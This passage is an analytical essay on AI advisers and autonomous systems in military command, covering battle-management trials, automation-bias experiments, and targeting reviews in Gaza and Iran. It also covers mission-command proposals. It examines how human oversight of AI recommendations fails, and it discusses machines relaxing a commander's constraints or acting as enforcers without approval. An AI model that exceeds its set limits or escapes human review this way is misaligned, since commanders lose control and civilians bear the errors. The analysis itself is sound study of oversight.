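The US Air Force has since run trials, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), with its own officers. The first took place in Las Vegas in April 2025, according to CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions*. Each sprint lasts two weeks and focuses on one kind of decision. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* describes how six companies and a military team in DASH 2 watched crews work without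 AI, built software to help them, and then compared the results. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) is the official account of DASH 3, which added Canadian and British officers.

| | DASH 2 (July 2025) | DASH 3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Choose the best weapon for a known target | Develop courses of action |
| **Machine speed** | Under 10 seconds | Under 1 minute, against about 19 for people |
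| **Number of options** | 30 times as many as people alone | More than people alone |
| **Quality** | About as accurate as people | 97 per cent of the best tool's plans viable, against 48 per cent for people |

At the end of DASH 2, the developers were still finding simple faults. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90.

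The lopsided DASH 3 result comes from a comparison that favoured the machines. The 97 per cent figure is for the best of several tools, while the 48 per cent figure is for the people as a whole. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the data beforehand so that its software could process it. The officers had to absorb about 20 pages of briefing and had an hour to solve problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a disabled navy ship adrift at sea. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organisers deliberately put the officers under stress.

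Breaking Defense points out that the AI tools had never been used in a joint headquarters either, and that both sides received the same briefing. A real war would also bring unfamiliar problems and little time. The speed advantage seems solid, and the organisers saw no hallucinations (confident but false output). But Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, said none of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that units can carry out.

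These figures compare machine plans with human ones, but an adviser's value depends on what a commander decides with its help. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, called some of the AI's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. The results would be more useful if they also showed how good the plans were once officers like Nguyen had finished them.

Officers used such advice in two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. Both exercises involved Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. In a game about the Pacific, the organisers discouraged one team from using Donovan at the outset. As soon as the rules allowed, the team asked it for a solution. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on the team's resources. The players noticed the flaw about 30 minutes into the game, and even then one of them objected that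 "the machine said it was okay". Wilcox and Metcalf think the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

In the other exercise, trainee strategists proposed an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their policy was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so they had not simply copied it. But the lead facilitator noticed that neither the trainees nor Donovan had mentioned Taiwan.

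Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that language models, by design, cannot produce insights for which they have no precedent. One exercise with one model is weak support for such a broad claim, and they call their own evidence anecdotal. GPT-4o did not raise Taiwan, but the students missed it too. A lack of precedent is an odd explanation for the model's omission, because its training data must have contained a great deal about Taiwan. The Pacific game supports a narrower and more believable lesson about automation bias, that officers who see a machine's plan before making their own may find it hard to abandon.

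### How advice steers a decision

An adviser without any authority can still heavily influence a commander's decision, partly by determining which options the commander sees. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need nearly 17 hours to look through one company's output. In practice, the software has to pick a handful for the commander to choose from.

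Suppose the AI watching the valley offers three options: hit the truck with a drone, artillery or a helicopter. The company commander can pick any of them or none. But because all three options are ways to destroy the truck, a commander in a hurry may not think of following it to where the crew keeps its rockets.

The order of the options also matters, because people tend to judge later plans against the first one they saw. Wilcox and Metcalf open their article with a fictional scene that adds time pressure. One AI reports a drone swarm over the Baltic with 98.7 per cent confidence and urges the duty officer to open fire. Another drafts the strike orders before she asks for them, and a countdown gives her 60 seconds. She can refuse, but approval takes one click, while any other decision would require her to start from nothing.

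Even an accurate confidence figure can mislead, because its meaning depends on what the software is designed to achieve. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, in 2016, was designed only to maximise its chance of winning. As Simpson explains, it would choose a 90 per cent chance of a narrow win over an 89 per cent chance of a crushing one. The difference hardly matters in Go, but military planning software with a similar goal might rank first a plan that is slightly more likely to capture a hill but would get many more of the attacking soldiers killed. A commander who saw only the two percentages would not know about the extra deaths.

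Simpson is more concerned about advice that a commander cannot assess at all. In AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, its 37th move shocked the expert commentators, who thought a good human player would never make it. The program put the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000, but the move proved decisive. Simpson calls this "unpredictable brilliance" and expects AI planners to show it as well. A commander who receives such a plan can see its dangers but not its benefits, so she has to take it on trust if she accepts it. She can defend rejecting it by ordinary military standards, but she may give up the advantage for which the army bought the AI.

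Simpson therefore fears that AI advice will be too original to judge, while Wilcox and Metcalf fear that it will not be original enough. They could both be right about different systems. AlphaGo improved by playing itself under fixed rules, and no army can practise a real war that way. The adjunct model faces a trade-off in either case. An adviser that only proposes what the commander would have thought of anyway does little more than save time, but the more its advice goes beyond the commander's own ideas, the less the commander's experience helps in deciding whether to follow it.

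Human staff officers also steer their commanders, some by padding a briefing with weak options so that their favourite stands out. But commanders get to know such officers, and other headquarters have different staff. A flaw in how Maven ranks targets could affect commands all over the world at once.

Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners think a problem through before they consult AI, and then use its output to look for their own blind spots. This takes little effort and would probably have helped the team in the Pacific game. It is much less practical for an officer who has only a minute to decide.

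### Smaller staffs with AI agents

Most headquarters are still organised much as they were in Napoleon's time, with separate sections for functions such as personnel, intelligence, operations and logistics. Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025), in *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, want to replace this structure with smaller teams of officers who direct AI agents. They think today's staffs are too slow for a war against China. Large command posts are also easy to find and destroy, as happened to Russian headquarters in Ukraine.

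They offer three designs. Suppose a brigade has to defend a ridge beside a river. In one design, called the Networked Staff, the familiar sections remain, but each works through its own agent. The intelligence agent predicts where the enemy will cross and passes this to the artillery agent, which proposes targets and checks them against the ammunition available. A few officers in each section review the results, which provides a check but slows the process. The whole design suffers if the links between the agents break.

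The Relational Staff replaces the sections with agents and groups them into rival planning teams. One team might plan to hold the river line, while another plans to attack before the enemy is ready. Each completes a full planning cycle in seconds, and the commander chooses between their plans. This design needs the fewest people and depends most on their quality, because an inexperienced commander would struggle to ask the agents the right questions. Jensen and Strohmeyer warn that China might blackmail or assassinate the few officers who could do the job.

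In the Adaptive Staff, a small team works out the defence with a planning agent. Other agents adjust the plan as supplies run down or the enemy moves, and send revised options back to the team. Because no plan is ever final, officers could be overwhelmed by revisions, or different parts of the force could pursue different priorities.

Jensen and Strohmeyer report that the Adaptive Staff "wins", but the evidence is thin because it rests on language models' opinions of how well language models would run a headquarters. They held three workshops with experienced officers, but ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude assessed the designs against a Chinese blockade, a missile bombardment and a landing. Jensen's article in Defense One makes the result sound stronger by claiming that the design "outperformed alternatives in each case". According to the official summary, Jensen and Strohmeyer's *Agentic Warfare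 and the Future of Military Operations*, the Pentagon's AI office funded the study and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, the maker of Donovan. To their credit, Jensen and Strohmeyer ask for several years of experiments comparing the designs directly.

A serious objection is that a smaller staff has fewer people who can challenge the AI. If an AI's plan contains a flaw and each officer who reads it has a 20 per cent chance of spotting it, ten officers checking independently will all miss it about 11 per cent of the time. Three officers will all miss it about 51 per cent of the time.

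Real officers do not check independently, though, which also weakens the case for large staffs. If all ten start from the same plan on the same screen, they may overlook the same thing. The Relational Staff's rival teams of AI agents are meant to provide disagreement instead. That could work if the teams make different mistakes, but agents that run on the same underlying model may well overlook the same things.

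Wilcox and Metcalf oppose reorganising staffs around agents for now. They argue that good staff officers treat a problem as their own, because soldiers' lives depend on their work, and that the person who briefs a plan has to understand it. Officers acquire much of that understanding through years of routine staff work, which the agents would take over. Jensen and Strohmeyer's proposal depends on officers who can audit the AI's recommendations and take control when the networks fail. They propose better education, but it's not obvious that education can replace those years of staff work, or that three people could suddenly do the work of thirty after a network failure.

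Keeping the officers in the room may not be enough either. In the article on The Cove, the battlegroup's intelligence officer, a young captain, disagrees with Niner+. The commander has known the captain for a few weeks and has worked with Niner+ for years. The captain is likely to lose that argument and, after a few more like it, may stop objecting. Then the commander dies in battle. The officer who takes over has no comparable experience and inherits an adviser that holds years of the dead commander's habits. If the new commander defers to Niner+ by instinct, the software is effectively in command, although nobody has changed its role.

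### A drone that warns of a crime

Probasco and Jang ask whether a drone could do what Hugh Thompson did during the My Lai massacre, a case that tests how far an AI can go and still be an adviser. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed between 175 and 500 people in the Vietnamese village, mostly old men, women and children. Thompson, a helicopter pilot, saw the killing from above. He landed and confronted Lieutenant William Calley, who told him to mind his own business. Thompson went to rescue some of the villagers and told his crew to shoot the American soldiers if the soldiers opened fire. In May 2025, Probasco and Jang thought a drone that could act as Thompson did was not yet possible but increasingly plausible.

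In the mildest version of this scenario, the drone sends the lieutenant pictures and a message that the people ahead appear to be unarmed civilians. The drone is an adviser here because it sends the message unasked and the lieutenant can ignore it. Its advice is unusually bold because it questions the unit's goal as well as its methods, though candid human staff officers do the same.

Suppose the drone also reports the lieutenant to headquarters for ignoring it. Probasco and Jang think the lieutenant keeps some freedom, like a player whose coach can drop them from the team. But if an officer must be able to ignore an adviser without penalty, the drone is now a kind of inspector to the lieutenant rather than an adviser. It is still an adviser to the colonel who receives the report, because the colonel decides what to do about it. The same drone can therefore fit the adjunct model for one officer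 and not for another.

If the drone threatens to shoot, as Thompson did, it is an enforcer and no longer anybody's adviser.

Even the mildest version has more force than it seems to. The law forbids the lieutenant to kill civilians whatever the drone reports, but a clear warning makes it much harder to claim ignorance. The warning could also be wrong. If the software mistakes armed men for villagers, soldiers may hesitate and die. The drone's designers must decide how forceful its warnings should be, from a line of text on a screen to a loud human voice on the radio. Probasco and Jang admit that it is hard to tell where coaching ends and manipulation begins.

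## Whether people really check what AI recommends

The tool and adjunct models both assume that a person looks at the software's output and can reject it. That right is useful only if people exercise it. In the Army War College's Pacific game, the players could have dropped Donovan's plan at any time, but they took about half an hour to notice what was wrong with it.

Psychologists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in pilots and doctors. Experiments with soldiers are rarer, and most evidence from real wars comes from inquiries into disasters and from anonymous sources.

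### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt. It can lead an officer to make an error of commission, such as striking a farmer's truck because the software labelled it a rocket launcher, or an error of omission, such as overlooking a real launcher because the software did not mark it.

The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, in which people trust their own judgement over a machine's advice even when the machine is more reliable. It can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

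Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had already run a large experiment on both failings, published in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice, and could then change their answer. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among the best informed. The pattern resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own understanding. But few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 answered both of the survey's factual questions about it correctly.

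### Cadets against the public

In May 2025 Kahn and Horowitz, now working with Laura Resnick Samotin of the US Military Academy at West Point, repeated the experiment with the academy's cadets. They invited 529 cadets taking a compulsory international relations course, and 236 took part for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

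Participants identified aircraft as friend or foe by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden. They then saw a recommendation, which could be right or wrong, and could keep or change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst, and the survey described the source as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. These three variables produced eight conditions, and in a ninth the participants received no advice.

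| | General public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct in practice rounds** | 52% | 77% |
| **Changed answer after advice from a well-tested source** | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| **Changed answer after advice from a source still in testing** | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| **Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier trials with AI advice** | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| **Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong** | 18.2% | 8.3% |
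| **Counted as algorithm aversion, as a share of easier trials with AI advice** | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public. The estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for the public (15.0 to 21.3), after allowing for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. The cadets also rightly gave more weight to a well-tested source, changing their answers nearly twice as often for one, while it made hardly any difference whether the source was an AI or a person.

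Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the gap, but they say they cannot prove it. The two surveys took place three years apart, and one group was entirely from an American academy while the other came from nine countries. Many members of the public were also probably guessing, since their practice score of 52 per cent is about what chance would produce with two possible answers, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The statistical adjustment for practice scores partly addresses this problem, although five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

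The aversion figures overstate actual aversion to AI advice. The cadets' percentages are out of 516 trials, nearly every easier trial in which they received AI advice. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted a cadet's first answer only about half the time. The 44 per cent therefore seems to include cadets who were right from the start, received advice that matched their answer and kept it, which is not aversion in any ordinary sense.

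A more important limitation for military use is that everyone in the experiment had to give an answer before seeing the advice, whereas an analyst using Maven usually sees the machine's suggestion first. The cadets also had no superior waiting for an answer and no list of two hundred more aircraft to get through.

### Patriot's two mistakes in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot's software followed rules written by engineers, whereas most modern AI learns from data. But Patriot crews had the same job as people who review AI recommendations today.

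On 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait fired at a British Tornado coming in to land and killed both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew's screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, flying straight at them. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their electronic query asking it to identify itself as friendly got no reply, probably because the Tornado's identification equipment had failed.

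The board found several causes. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad, because its designers had based it on missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq might have, and the descending Tornado fitted it. The crew's training had focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider air picture, which might have shown them a friendly aircraft.

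On 2 April the system wrongly classified an American navy F/A-18 Hornet as a ballistic missile. Patriot missiles destroyed the jet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found in a 2005 report on Patriot's performance that the system worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software. That approach made sense for a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles and the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties. With some 60 Patriot units deployed, batteries potentially encountered friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very low error rate was likely to kill somebody. The board wanted operators to have more involvement and control.

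Automation bias partly explains the Tornado incident, but the crew did make a check. The only check available relied on equipment that had failed, and they would have learned little by looking at the same symbol for another minute. To catch a machine's mistakes, reviewers need some information that the machine has not already interpreted.

### Lavender and the twenty-second review

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system that Israel's military used in Gaza. His six sources, all anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers also said that the army had checked a sample of several hundred names, found Lavender right about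 90 per cent of the time, and then allowed its wide use.

The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people its forces could attack. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone was one. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it was lawful.

Both sides agree that the system existed and that analysts used it, but they disagree about whether analysts independently examined its recommendations. A rule requiring such an examination does not prove that one took place, and the testimony of six officers may not hold for every unit. Records of when analysts opened and approved each file could settle much of the dispute, but the public has only the testimony and the denial.

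Based on later reporting by the *Washington Post*, Kahn and colleagues think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong. They think Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. That would clear individual analysts of automation bias, but it would not make the strikes more accurate. If commanders decide that 90 per cent is good enough, an analyst who approves a 90 per cent match is following orders. Training analysts to doubt the machine more would do little to help, because the error is in the commanders' policy.

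### The 2026 campaign against Iran

The American and Israeli campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. Its scale is much better documented than its review process. *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (Schogol, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a sworn declaration that AI helped American forces "deploy over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". The number of targets passed 1,000 in the first day and reached 13,000 after a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

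The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a speech in which Stanley said that Maven also proposed which unit should strike each target and how.

Two thousand targets in 96 hours is about one every three minutes. The time spent on each target may have been longer, because many officers work at once and some of the targets had been on American lists for years. Twenty reviewers on duty around the clock would have had nearly an hour for each target, while two would have had less than six minutes. It is impossible to tell from the pace alone whether they checked properly without knowing how many reviewers there were.

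The military says that people made the final decisions. It described its AI tools as a way to "help us sift through vast amounts of data in seconds", according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). General Votel, who led US Central Command until 2019, told Schogol that his staff had often left information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts to process it, and that he favours using AI to help select targets. Former officials who spoke to O'Connor thought that the systems had largely worked as programmed but that the people behind them might be unable to keep up.

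The most disputed strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab on the first day. It killed more than 120 children, according to reports cited in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026). Iranian state media gave a toll of 168 children and 14 adults. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told a congressional committee in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike, but Washington has not accepted responsibility.

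In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike, and that this was a war crime. It concluded that American forces had failed in their obligation "to do everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military objective. American officials did not reply to the mission's requests for information. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission's finding that the United States acted with "recklessness". The mission also cited civil society organisations that thought the most likely explanation was failures of verification, including reliance on outdated intelligence.

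Most of the detail about how this happened comes from unnamed sources:

- People briefed on a preliminary American inquiry said that Central Command had used target coordinates based on old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*.
- An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them, but in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* takes this from a *Los Angeles Times* report.
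- Senior commanders bypassed database warnings that their intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two people told CNN that they did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, as Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports.

These accounts mostly concern human failures. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the compound had probably been on a list people had compiled over decades, while the military mainly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. The Pentagon has kept its own inquiry secret, though lawmakers say the investigating officer submitted a first version in April. Amnesty International has asked investigators to examine whether AI played a part in the intelligence, the targeting decision or the precautions. No investigation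 has publicly confirmed or ruled out that it did.

Even if AI had nothing to do with the school, the strike is relevant to whether people check AI's recommendations. Reviewers ordinarily had a day or two before a strike to recheck a target that had been on the list for years. Public satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. If CNN's sources are right, commanders were in a hurry and went ahead despite a computer warning that the information was old. Commanders who override a warning to save time can hardly be relied on to catch a mistake that AI presents as certain, without any warning.

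### How many mistakes get through

Suppose an AI recommends 1,000 targets to a headquarters, and one in ten is wrong. If reviewers catch 30 per cent of the errors, they reject 30 wrong targets and approve the other 70. If they also approve all 900 correct ones, about 7 per cent of the strikes they authorise are mistakes. Those strikes still satisfy a rule requiring a human in the loop, because a person approved each one.

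If the commander halves the time for each review, the effect depends on how people find errors. One reasonable assumption is that each second has the same chance of revealing an error not yet found. If the full time leaves 70 per cent of errors undetected, half the time then leaves the square root of 0.70, or about 84 per cent. Reviewers would approve about 84 of every 100 wrong recommendations instead of 70.

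Working twice as fast can increase the number of wrong approvals, because a headquarters that speeds up its reviews usually does so to handle more targets. If the same reviewers use the time they save to consider another 1,000 recommendations, they approve about 167 wrong ones.

| | Recommendations | Wrong | Caught | Wrongly approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full review time** | 1,000 | 100 | 30 | 70 |
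| **Half the time** | 1,000 | 100 | 16 | 84 |
| **Half the time, twice the volume** | 2,000 | 200 | 33 | 167 |
| **Full review time, software with half the error rate** | 1,000 | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| **No effective review, software with half the error rate** | 1,000 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Other assumptions give worse results. If the only useful check is to fetch a recent satellite photograph, and this takes more than half the original time, reviewers given half the time will miss all 100 errors. The 30 per cent figure is also only an illustration. The West Point cadets resisted wrong advice far more often than that, but their pictures showed them everything they needed.

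In the last row of the table, software that makes half as many mistakes leads to fewer wrong strikes even if nobody catches any of them. This matters because better software may make people less careful. Lyell and Coiera's review of experiments, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

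This doesn't mean armies should drop human review. The calculation counts all errors equally, and a reviewer who catches only a few might still catch the one involving the school. Better software also doesn't help with errors already in its input data.

### People make mistakes without AI too

Defenders of AI targeting can fairly object that people also approve bad targets without AI. Albergotti thinks AI would probably not have made the mistake in Minab, because comparing satellite images more closely or doing a simple internet search could have revealed the school. On this view, critics hold AI to a standard that no human staff has ever met, much as a single crash can turn the public against self-driving cars that are safer on average than human drivers.

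The available evidence does not show whether Maven or human analysts are better at identifying objects. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at about 60 per cent, against 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Those figures are now old, image recognition has improved, and the data do not cover analysts who use the software.

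Evidence from actual strikes is scarce. In *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the monitoring group Airwars examined early American use of AI in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased after AI arrived, with no evidence that AI had reduced it. This does not prove that AI caused the increase, since the number of strikes, the kinds of target and the rules of engagement can change at the same time. In 2024 a Central Command official publicly credited Maven with helping to identify the targets of particular strikes, the first time the American military had done so. Airwars notes reports of up to three civilian deaths in those strikes, and the Pentagon later admitted one casualty. One case this small cannot show whether people would have done better without Maven.

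A proper comparison would give the same cases, under the same time pressure, to people alone, to software alone and to people using software. The cases should come from past operations whose facts investigators have since established, with some known errors hidden among them. Airports use a similar test for security screeners, in which software inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans. An army could do this in an exercise to measure what share of the errors its reviewers catch, without endangering anyone.

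The comparison would have to count the number of mistakes as well as the rate. Suppose an unaided staff approves 100 strikes and 5 per cent are wrong, while a staff with AI approves 1,000 and 3 per cent are wrong. The second staff is more accurate, but it makes 30 mistakes instead of five. Whether that is an improvement depends on the value of the extra 900 strikes. Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat, told O'Connor that targeting systems do not address whether more and faster strikes lead to victory, and that leaders have confused striking more and faster with winning.

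### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest remedy is to make people record their own view before they see the AI's advice, much as Wilcox and Metcalf recommend for planners. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 people, who used AI advice to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. These measures reduced overreliance more than adding an explanation to the advice did. But participants liked them less, and people who already enjoyed thinking hard benefited most. Developers who sell software on its speed are also unlikely to include such a step unless the customer insists.

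Training can help people check a machine's recommendations if it includes the machine's failures. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Students who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been warned that it could fail, although the experience did not completely prevent inadequate checking. By contrast, the training of the Patriot crew in Kuwait paid little attention to false alarms.

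Explanations do not reliably prevent misplaced trust in AI. A review by Romeo and Conti (2025), which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective designs make users think critically and verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Test results may be more useful, since the cadets responded to how thoroughly a source had been tested.

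Armies can also use AI to check people's work. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures since the strike in Minab and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Some targeting experts want software to compare proposed targets with public sources such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person for review, according to The Decoder. Such a check could have found the school within seconds. Reviewers would have the independent information that the Patriot crew lacked, but commanders would need to give them time to read it.

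## AI as a subordinate under a human commander

People need time and a working link to the machine to review an AI's recommendations properly, and a force in a fast or distant fight may have neither. Under the subordinate model, humans therefore make their main decision at the start of the mission.

In the strict form of subordination, a human commander gives the machine an intent, limits, and conditions under which it must stop. The machine chooses the method. If it loses contact with the commander, it carries on within the limits until it finishes or meets a stopping condition.

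The drone sent to stop launches from the valley, for example, already had limits, such as no strikes near the school. The company commander might also tell it to break off if a ceasefire begins or if it goes six hours without contact. A cruise missile also keeps flying without contact, but it only carries out a decision because people have already chosen its target.

### The argument from jammed links

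Hepworth and colleagues and Nichols reach this model by roughly the same argument:

1. In war, enemies will jam the links between people and machines, and some decisions will come too fast for people to make.
2. Constant human supervision fails under those conditions.
3. Armies already govern decisions they cannot supervise, by delegating them under mission command.
4. Commanders should therefore command capable machines as subordinates instead of operating them.

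The claim about jamming and speed is well founded for machines near the enemy. Hepworth and colleagues point out that military robots face an opponent who is trying to make them fail, and who can attack the link if a robot depends on a continuous one. Nichols wants units to run software agents on their own hardware for the same reason, although larger models usually perform better. Jamming and speed matter much less to a staff planning next week's fuel deliveries, because they have time to check the plan.

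Designers could make a machine return to base, hold fire or wait when supervision fails, instead of giving it discretion. An enemy who learned this could send every drone home by jamming it, so armies have a reason to want drones with some discretion. But stopping does more harm in some cases than in others. A passenger may die if an ambulance waits for instructions, while a commander often gets another chance after a drone holds fire.

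Commanders have delegated successfully over long distances since the Prussians, but to people who share their training and language and who know they may have to explain their actions afterwards. The argument for treating AI as a subordinate must also assume that machines either meet these conditions or can be delegated to without them.

### Command in place of control

Hepworth and colleagues call their version "meaningful human command" and want it to replace meaningful human control. The machine would act by itself within bounds set by a commander's intent, rather than under an operator who oversees it and can intervene. It could also divide its mission into parts and delegate them to other machines.

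They think it makes little sense to build autonomous systems and then restrict them so much that a person can supervise every step. In their scheme, safety comes from testing and certification before the operation, training with the soldiers who will use the machine, and clear rules about when it must report. Robots would also have the equivalent of a rank, indicating which missions they are fit for and how information should reach them.

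The philosopher Kate Devitt had introduced the phrase "meaningful human command" in 2023 with a different meaning. Devitt proposed "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients record their wishes about future medical treatment. These would list well-bounded actions that an autonomous system may take in a range of scenarios. A directive might let a vehicle switch to either of two other roads if the main one is blocked. Under Hepworth and colleagues' approach, the vehicle could take a route nobody had considered, as long as it served the purpose. Devitt's approach keeps human judgement closer to the act, but it helps only in situations somebody foresaw.

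### An evacuation without a driver

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their idea with a fictional battle. A soldier is badly wounded and needs surgery, but enemy air defences make a helicopter too dangerous. The commander decides to use an uncrewed ground vehicle, which the army has tested and certified for such missions.

The vehicle offers three routes. One is fast but crosses open ground, another runs partly under trees, and the third is well hidden but steep and slow. The commander picks the route under the trees and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a change of route adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and make a recommendation. The vehicle repeats the main points back, much as a human subordinate would in a backbrief.

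On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down, which adds 2 or 3 per cent to the journey. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The only workable detour adds 7 per cent, so the vehicle sends a message, which does not get through. It takes the detour anyway. The commander approves this once contact returns, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

The vehicle is an adviser while it proposes routes and becomes a subordinate when it starts driving. Its decision at the tree seems right, though it was easy. For a one-hour journey, the limit would have been three minutes, and the detour took just over four. The order required the vehicle to notify the commander but didn't specify whether to wait for an answer.

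Hepworth and colleagues describe the vehicle as relaxing the commander's constraints to serve the intent. This is reasonable when the constraint is a few minutes' delay, but it would be alarming if the constraint were a ban on strikes near a school. A human lieutenant usually knows which constraints can be relaxed to serve the intent and which cannot, but a commander of machines would have to specify this for every constraint.

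The story also leaves out the hardest case, because the vehicle never uses force. Hepworth and colleagues themselves list the intent to harm as one of three factors that set military robots apart from civilian ones, along with an intelligent enemy and the pressure to decide quickly.

### Testing the principles of mission command

In a 2020 paper for the Association of the United States Army, Bunker assessed whether principles of mission command could apply to machines. Hepworth and colleagues reconsidered six of Bunker's conclusions in light of their story and recent advances in AI.

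| Principle | Bunker (2020) | Hepworth and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk acceptance** | Yes | Yes |
| **Disciplined initiative** | Yes and no | Yes, within set bounds |
| **Mission orders** | Yes and no | Yes |
| **Commander's intent** | Yes and no | Yes |
| **Shared understanding** | Yes and no | Yes, in a limited, functional sense |
| **Mutual trust** | No | No |

"Yes and no" meant the answer depended on the task. A machine can follow a simple order, but a broad mission contains implied tasks that it may miss, and the confusion of battle can make the commander's intent unclear. The evidence seems to support Bunker's caution more than the revised column. AI has improved enormously since 2020, but a story cannot show that real machines grasp intent, because its writers decide what the vehicle does.

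The revised verdict on shared understanding is especially hard to accept, because Hepworth and colleagues themselves report that researchers have measured it only from the human side. Questionnaires can show whether soldiers understand a robot, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure, or even define, a robot's understanding of the mission.

Both columns may also overstate machines' ability to accept risk. Machines are good at estimating risks, but accepting a risk means deciding that the goal is worth the possible loss. In the story, the vehicle estimated the danger of each route and the commander chose between them.

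### Subordinates that cannot be punished

The most familiar objection is that nobody can punish a machine. Rob Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, says in the US Army War College podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)* (Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke) that computers will not be "wracked by regret" or stand trial for war crimes. He adds that they could not explain to relatives why a son has come home in a body bag.

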